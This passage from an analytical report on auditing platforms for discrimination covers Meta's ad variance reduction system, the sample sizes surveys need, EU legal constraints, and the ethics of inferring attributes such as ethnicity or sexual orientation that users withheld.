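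The system compares the people who could have seen an advertisement with those who did. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, define the difference, which they call variance, as the share of views that would have to move between groups for the two to match:

variance = ½ × Σ | group's share of actual views − group's share of the eligible audience |

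The eligible audience is weighted by how many advertisements of any kind each person has recently seen. In an example with 1,000 users, group A makes up 60% of the audience but 71% of viewers. If everyone sees the same number of advertisements, the variance is 10.6%.

Meta estimates race with BISG, adds noise to the totals and periodically updates the variance. A controller then decides whether to raise the advertiser's bid for each user. It receives a numerical summary of the user and information on which groups have seen too few of the ads, but not the user's race. The summary must still contain some information about race for the controller to shift views between racial groups, so the system relies on proxies.

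The settlement set targets for the share of advertisements with low variance. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviews the system, confirmed in its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) that Meta had exceeded every target. The table covers advertisements with more than 1,000 views. The earlier figures come from Guidehouse's first report in June 2023.

| Advertisements with | First period: target | First period: result | May–August 2024: target | May–August 2024: result |
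|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by estimated race of at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race of at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

These thresholds protect small groups poorly. If a minority makes up 10% of the eligible audience and gets none of an advertisement's views, the variance is exactly 10%, and the advertisement passes the looser test. If the minority gets 5% of the views, half its share of the eligible audience, the advertisement passes the stricter test too.

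In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) found other gaps in the settlement. It counts views instead of people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. It also counts every advertisement equally, however many people see it. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political advertisements, the most-viewed 19% accounted for 79% of all views. Meta could leave the most-viewed 19% of its housing advertisements uncorrected and still meet the 81% target for race.

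Imana and colleagues also tested the system without Meta's help. They uploaded lists of voters from North Carolina, where the voter register includes race, and built the lists so that they could infer a viewer's race from their location. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, with the correction switched on for one advertisement in each pair. In all 18 pairs that tested race, variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. But they had to estimate the eligible audience from the corrected advertisements, which makes those advertisements look closer to the target.

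The effects on reach and cost do not depend on that estimate. With the correction, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. For a hair product advertisement that would otherwise go mostly to Black women, both groups being compared saw it less often in four of six tests. An advertisement can therefore become fairer by Meta's measure without anyone being more likely to see it. Imana and colleagues instead split the budget between groups, and reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did.

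Meta extended the correction to American job and credit advertisements in October 2023, as Austin (2023) announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*. The settlement's targets do not apply to those advertisements. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product advertisement as housing, 43–44% of its views went to Black users. The share was 55–60% when they labelled it as employment or credit, not far below the 60–65% without any correction.

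### How many people must answer a survey?

A survey doesn't need estimates of race, but it needs many respondents if the minority is small. Suppose 40% of majority users and 35% of minority users see a job advertisement, and the minority makes up 10% of users. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a random sample, the number of respondents is

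n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 / 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 0.1) / 0.05² ≈ 8,000

In a sample of about 8,000 people, about 800 would belong to the minority, and this small group causes nearly 90% of the uncertainty. Two groups of about 1,470 people each would be enough, but the auditor could recruit them only by knowing in advance who belongs to the minority. With a sample of 4,000, the audit would miss the gap about half the time. If 6% of those invited answered, the same share as among LinkedIn's US members, the platform would have to invite about 133,000 people to get 8,000 answers.

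Noise further increases the number of respondents needed. Suppose the survey firm protects respondents by randomly switching 5% of answers to the other group. A third of the people recorded as minority would then actually belong to the majority, and the measured gap would shrink from 5 points to 3.4. The auditor can correct for this because the switching rate is known, but needs about 13,400 respondents instead of 8,000. Noise added to totals distorts rates much more in small groups than in large ones. An error of 10 viewers changes the rate by about 0.1 points in a group of 8,000 people and by 12.5 points in a group of 80.

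Recruiting more respondents does not help if a particular kind of user refuses to answer. Suppose the platform invites 16,000 people, of whom 1,600 belong to the minority, and half of them answer. The table shows what happens if 40% of one set of minority users answer instead of 50%.

| Who answers less often | Minority respondents | Share of them who saw the advertisement | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
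| Nobody | 800 | 35.0% | 5.0 points |
| Minority users who did not see it | 696 | 40.2% | −0.2 points |
| Minority users who saw it | 744 | 30.1% | 9.9 points |

In the second row, 104 additional refusals among 16,000 people make the gap disappear. This could happen if minority users who feel neglected by the platform don't trust its survey. The platform can compare response rates between people who did and did not see the advertisement, but here the rates would be 50% and 49%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

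### Data donated by users

Users can also give data directly to an auditor. The GDPR entitles them to a copy of their personal data, which they can give to a university or campaign group along with their ethnicity, or they can install software that records the advertisements they see. The auditor then has both the results and the attributes, and the platform receives no new information about anyone.

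As with a survey, detecting the 5-point gap would take about 8,000 donors. Donating is more work than answering one question, and the people willing to do it may be unusually interested in privacy or discrimination. The donated copy may also omit what the auditor needs most, such as which advertisements a person was eligible to see but did not. On a social network, it can contain messages and other information from friends who never agreed to donate.

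### Totals from a statistics office

A Dutch audit used group data from official registers. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, used an algorithm to assign students to risk categories, which its staff used to decide whom to investigate for fraud. After concerns about bias against students with a non-European migration background, DUO asked Statistics Netherlands for help. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), Statistics Netherlands supplied totals on the countries of birth and origin of grant recipients for 2014, 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2022.

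These totals describe the grant recipients themselves, unlike the postcode statistics that van Bekkum considered unsuitable. DUO did not need to learn any individual student's background.

Such totals can give an exact answer if they are broken down by result. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 students with grants have a non-European background, as do 200 of the 500 under investigation. The agency is then investigating 10% of students with a non-European background and 3.75% of the others. If the office supplied only the first total, the rate for students with a non-European background could be anything from 0% to 25%.

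The office has to refuse some requests. If it reported totals for a list of 500 students and then for the same list without one of them, the difference would reveal that student's background. Its categories also limit the audit. The Dutch definition covers people who were born outside Europe or have a parent who was. It excludes a student whose grandparents came from Suriname but whose parents were born in the Netherlands, although an algorithm might treat that student the same way as those the definition covers.

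A social network would find this harder than a grants agency would. Many accounts lack the full name, date of birth and address that an office needs to find someone in its registers, and some users give false names. The network would also be telling a public body who its users are, which could be sensitive for a dating app.

### What could run in the European Union

Article 4a of the AI Act lets a platform process ethnicity data to find bias, but condition (d) bars other parties from receiving them. It therefore matters who collects the data, because a platform that collects them under Article 4a cannot pass them to an outside auditor.

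| Arrangement | Under EU law as it stands |
|---|---|
| An independent body surveys users and returns totals | Possible with explicit consent |
| A platform collects ethnicity under Article 4a and passes it to a third party | Barred on a literal reading |
| Two teams in one company compute on encrypted estimates | Probably allowed if strictly necessary |
| Users donate data to a university | Possible with explicit consent, except for friends' data |
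| A statistics office returns totals | Depends on national law |
| A platform adjusts advertising bids by estimated race | Doubtful |

Meta's Instagram survey could probably run in Europe because respondents give their answers voluntarily to an outside firm. They would need a way to withdraw consent. Meta knows which random number belongs to each user, so it could ask the universities to delete the corresponding shares. A platform that collected the answers itself under Article 4a could argue that an encrypted share reveals nothing and is not the data that condition (d) protects, though the Act does not settle this.

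In principle, LinkedIn's design fits Article 4a best, because no other company receives the data and the system deletes them after each test. But few European countries have the census tables that BISG needs. Osoba and colleagues suggest using other sources of demographic data in the EU but consider the practical barriers substantial. Imana and colleagues' method also depends on American data, in this case a voter register that includes race.

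Meta's correction of housing advertisements could breach the Digital Services Act's ban on advertising based on sensitive profiles, because the controller uses estimates of race to learn which users to raise bids for.

Totals from a statistics office are normally not personal data, so a platform may receive them without relying on Article 4a. A platform that could get suitable totals would also struggle to show, under condition (a), that it has to collect its own data on ethnicity.

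### Trust, cost and categories

One objection is that the audited company often chooses its own auditor. Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, although the Justice Department had to agree. Guidehouse receives totals for each advertisement and recalculates the variance from them, so its figures match Meta's to the decimal. It also tested the calculation on artificial data, but it can't check whether the totals are true. Independent test advertisements, like those of Imana and colleagues, partly address this objection. The testers choose the audience and work out race without Meta's estimates, though they still rely on the views, reach and costs that Meta reports to every advertiser.

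Companies have also tried to win trust through their choice of partners. Two of the universities in Meta's survey mainly serve Black and Hispanic students. In *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022) thank reviewers from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Harvard's Data Privacy Lab. In *Meta’s Racial Identification Data Survey Holds Promise* (The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, 2022), the coalition's president, Maya Wiley, supported the Instagram survey but accused technology platforms of having ignored civil rights abuses for too long. Such support may persuade more people to answer, but reviewing a design does not show that a company follows it.

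Encrypted systems are also expensive. Osoba and colleagues found that testing software shared by two parties cost at least ten times as much as testing comparable software for one party. They note that an auditor trusted by both sides could leave out much of the encryption and keep only the private matching of records. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (2024) also covers cheaper options, including methods that require no new data collection.

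The hardest objection concerns the categories. In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) argue that technical methods largely ignore who governs the data and how sorting people into groups can add to their oppression. Encryption does not solve this, because someone has to define the groups before anyone can encrypt the data. LinkedIn's six categories have no place for people of Middle Eastern origin. The US government added a category for them in 2024, but its agencies have until March 2029 to adopt it. Europe has no common list, and Osoba and colleagues point out that migration status, religion, Roma descent and African descent matter to different degrees in different member states.

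A survey can let people choose several groups or describe themselves in their own words, which a surname table or a population register cannot do. But finer categories make smaller groups, so the survey needs more respondents. If a group makes up 1% of users instead of 10%, detecting the same 5-point gap takes about 72,000 respondents.

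## Is it acceptable to infer an attribute that a user withheld?

Inferring a withheld attribute is easiest to defend when an auditor only wants to compare groups, has already tried asking people, and keeps no individual labels afterwards. It is hardest to defend when a user has explicitly refused to answer. A blank field usually shows neither refusal nor agreement. Leaving a field blank protects people less than they may expect, because their friends' profiles can reveal some of the missing information.

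### How much can a user keep back?

Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, published *Gaydar* in the October 2009 issue of First Monday. They analysed 4,080 Facebook profiles from the MIT network. Gay men in this sample had about seven times as many gay friends as straight men did, according to FlowingData. DaniWeb reports that 33 men described themselves as gay, 21 as bisexual and 1,544 as straight. The students knew that ten of the men who did not state their orientation were gay, and their program identified all ten. It worked less well for lesbians and bisexual people, according to The Escapist.

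Ten correct answers are weak evidence. A program that finds only three-quarters of gay men would still identify all ten about once in 18 attempts. Lafsky (2009) notes in *Computer Program Can "Out" Gay Facebook Users* that the students could not check all their predictions, so the number of false alarms is unknown. If the program found all 33 gay men but also flagged 5% of the straight men, 77 of the 110 men it flagged would be straight.

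A much larger study, *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014), had mixed results. It used 3.4 million public profiles from Friendster, an early social network that has since closed. About a million of these users had stated a romantic interest in men, women or both. The researchers hid this information for some of them and predicted it from the people around them in the network. At best, 60% of the women the model labelled as gay were gay, but it found only 2–4% of all gay women.

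For gay men, the accuracy of the predictions depended heavily on how many other users disclosed their orientation. Sarigol and colleagues measured accuracy with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level predictions and 1 for perfect ones. According to their fitted lines, raising the share of users who disclose from 10% to 90% adds 0.19 to kappa for gay men but only 0.016 for heterosexual men, so other users' disclosures reduced gay men's privacy far more.

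Staying off a network does not fully protect people either, because members who upload their contact lists tell the platform whom they know outside it. Friendster numbered accounts in the order people joined, so Sarigol and colleagues could test what the platform might have predicted about people before they joined. One test predicted categories that combined gender with sexual orientation, and was right for 52% of people with at least one friend already on the network. That is a modest result, because heterosexual men alone made up 47% of the users with a stated interest.

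Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, also found that members' data could predict the sexual orientation and relationship status of non-members. Predictions improved faster when both the network's size and its members' willingness to share contact lists grew.

Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, used data on friends who had joined Twitter earlier to predict where people lived, which can serve as a proxy for ethnicity. The median error was 69 kilometres, compared with about 6,300 for predictions from random users, and the predicted city was correct in 32% of cases. The researchers identified friends from tweets that people sent after joining, so some of these ties may not have existed before then.

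### When friends of friends reveal more than friends

Gender is often hard to infer from friends because homophily by gender can be weak. In *Monophily in social networks introduces similarity among friends-of-friends*, Altenburger and Ugander (2018) found that gender can still be inferred from a pattern they call monophily, in which some people have mostly female friends and others mostly male friends, whatever their own gender.

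Suppose a college has equal numbers of women and men. Women make up 80% of friends for half the students and 20% for the other half, regardless of the students' own gender. On average, half of a woman's friends are women. But 80% of her friends are people who mostly befriend women, so the share of women among her friends' other friends is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

The real pattern was much weaker. The figures for Amherst College in the preprint *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender* (2017) correspond to about 52% in this calculation. But students have many more friends of friends than friends, so even a small difference can add up to a usable signal. Across 97 American college networks, friends of friends were considerably better than friends for ranking students by likely gender. But at MIT, when the researchers used a fixed cut-off, a vote among friends labelled more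 students correctly.

In *Taipan*, Song and Palanisamy (2026) inferred several sensitive attributes at once. On Pokec, they correctly predicted every hidden attribute for 47–57% of users, compared with 18–22% when guessing only from how common each attribute was. When they instead learned from an unrelated dataset, their predictions of bank clients' attributes were barely better than chance. The most exposed people had many ties, mostly to others like themselves.

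Loss of privacy and wrong labels therefore tend to affect different people. A minority user with mostly minority friends can keep little private, while one with mostly majority friends is more likely to get the wrong label.

### The case for inference

A platform can discriminate without knowing who belongs to which group, and its not knowing doesn't help the people affected. The US tax authority, for example, audited Black taxpayers far more often than others, even though it didn't record anyone's race. The researchers who discovered this estimated taxpayers' race without their permission, but no one had refused to disclose it to the authority, because it had never asked.

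Withholding an attribute can also affect other people. In the earlier survey example, about 100 extra refusals hid a real gap. Minority users who withhold their ethnicity can make it harder for others to prove discrimination, just as friends who disclose their orientation reduce a gay user's privacy. Letting each user decide what to disclose therefore does not fully protect either privacy or fairness.

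Supporters of inference can also separate measurement from decisions about individuals, as LinkedIn does in its tests. An estimate used only for measurement need not change what any user sees. This defense is weaker when estimates are used to train or adjust a model, because wrong labels can then affect people's results.

Finally, if a company discriminates, it benefits when nobody measures the discrimination. A company's privacy objection is especially weak if it already infers users' sensitive interests to sell advertising.

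People who support collecting sensitive data do not always support inferring it. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights backed Meta's Instagram survey, but that survey asked people to describe themselves and did not infer the race of those who did not answer.

### The case against inference

People may withhold an attribute because they do not want the platform to know it. Luo and colleagues object that methods such as FairGNN and FairAC can create privacy risks by "reconstructing deliberately withheld data". This objection applies more to FairGNN than to FairAC, which does not assign users to groups. It is also hard to reconcile with Luo and colleagues' description of their own method, FairGE, as restoring the original sensitive attributes.

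Even if a platform could work out an attribute that a user withheld, that does not by itself justify an auditor in inferring it. Garcia stressed that the Friendster results did not show that platforms were building profiles of non-members, according to Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*. Garcia also avoided writing a program that could build them. An auditor who labels every silent user goes further than Garcia did, because the auditor actually makes the inferences.

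Wrong labels also cause harm. In a country that punishes homosexuality, a leaked label can endanger someone whether or not it is correct. Andrus and Villeneuve list misclassification, uses that people did not expect and the growth of surveillance among the risks of collecting demographic data for fairness.

Inference also forces people into categories a developer chose. Sarigol and colleagues used birth sex and stated romantic interests, though they acknowledged that people define gender and orientation in other ways. Altenburger and Ugander treated gender as binary and excluded students who had not disclosed it. A model trained on two genders will assign a non-binary user to one of them, so auditors who rely on it cannot tell whether the platform treats non-binary users worse.

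*Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (Gelman, Mattson and Simpson, 2018) criticises attempts to detect sexual orientation from visual cues for leaving out the social context. The criticism also applies to friendship data, because the number of gay friends someone has does not show how that person identifies or whom they have told.

The labels can also leak or be used for another purpose. In 2013, a Facebook bug exposed the e-mail addresses and phone numbers of about 6 million users to their friends, according to Science News. Some users then found phone numbers on their profiles that they had never given Facebook, which had taken them from friends' contact lists. People cannot undo the disclosure of their ethnicity or sexual orientation by changing it, as they can with a phone number.

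Deleting the inferred labels reduces the risk of leaks, and a sample of people who state their own group can show how many labels are wrong, but neither undoes the platform's decision to override users' choice to withhold the attribute.

### Estimates for groups only

One compromise is to publish only group totals and keep no individual labels. This protects users from decisions based on a guess about them, but the platform then cannot find and compensate the people who lost out. Auditors must also suppress totals for very small groups, because the totals could reveal someone's attribute. The smallest minorities may therefore get no audit.

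Reporting only group totals does not settle the objection to inference if the auditor first estimates each user's ethnicity. A user may object to that estimate even if the system deletes it a second later. Comparing districts avoids individual estimates, but may leave a range of possible gaps too wide to show which group is worse off.

An auditor could also compare users by the share of their friends who have stated that they belong to a minority. If people with mostly minority friends see fewer job advertisements, the auditor can report that disparity without guessing anyone's ethnicity. However, this comparison does not measure a gap between ethnic groups, and it still uses information that friends may have disclosed for another reason.

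### Notice and a right to object

A platform could announce the audit, explain which data it will use and let people opt out before it estimates anyone's attributes. This respects users who object strongly, provided they see the notice. Many people ignore such notices, so not opting out is weak evidence that they agree.

The harm to the audit depends on who objects, because objections can distort the measured gap just as refusals to answer a survey can.

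On a social network, an objection has to cover more than the objector's own label. A user who has stated their religion may not want the platform to use it to infer a friend's. If the platform must ignore that user's answer when estimating other users' religions, each objection makes several other labels less reliable.

### Asking again for this one purpose

A platform could instead ask users who withheld the attribute whether they would share it for the audit, promise to use the answer only for that purpose, and keep it off their profiles. Users could then describe themselves or explicitly decline. The audit would not cover everyone, and the people who trust the platform least may still not answer.

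The platform can improve the result by concentrating on a random sample of those who did not answer. Suppose 6,000 of 100,000 users answer a first survey, which shows no gap. The platform then contacts 10,000 of the others personally, and nearly all of them answer. If their answers show a gap of 6 points, the estimate for everyone is

0.06 × 0 + 0.94 × 6 = 5.6 points

This assumes that both groups responded to the first survey at the same rate. Nearly complete responses are also unlikely, and offering a large payment for them could pressure poorer users. Still, answers that a smaller sample of people chose to give may be more useful than guesses about everybody.

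If the second survey fails, the platform has a stronger reason to consider inference than if it had never asked. But it should not infer the answers of people who explicitly refused, because that would make the option to refuse meaningless.

### Does a blank field mean "do not audit me"?

Users may leave a profile field blank because they did not notice it, found no suitable option or did not want other users to see the answer. A person who hides their religion from colleagues may be happy for an auditor to count them, and someone who displays it publicly may still object to an audit. The platform should therefore ask users separately whether it may show the information and whether it may use it to check for discrimination.

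An explicit "prefer not to say" is a refusal, but some rules override it. US mortgage rules have long required lenders who meet an applicant in person to record ethnicity, race and sex from appearance or surname if the applicant declines to state them. This is easier to justify than inferring a user's sexual orientation from their friends, because the lender can already see the applicant and may discriminate based on what they see. Inferring orientation from friends could reveal something that nobody at the platform knew before.

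Respecting refusals can make an audit much less conclusive. Suppose an audit covers 10,000 users and 200 refuse to state their group. Of those 200, 75 saw the advertisement. Among the rest, 315 of 900 minority users and 3,560 of 8,900 majority users saw it, a gap of 5 percentage points. Depending on which groups the 200 belong to, the gap for all 10,000 could be from −0.6 to 9.8 points. The extremes are unlikely, but the auditor should report them. Test advertisements could provide further evidence without anyone guessing the group of a user who refused.
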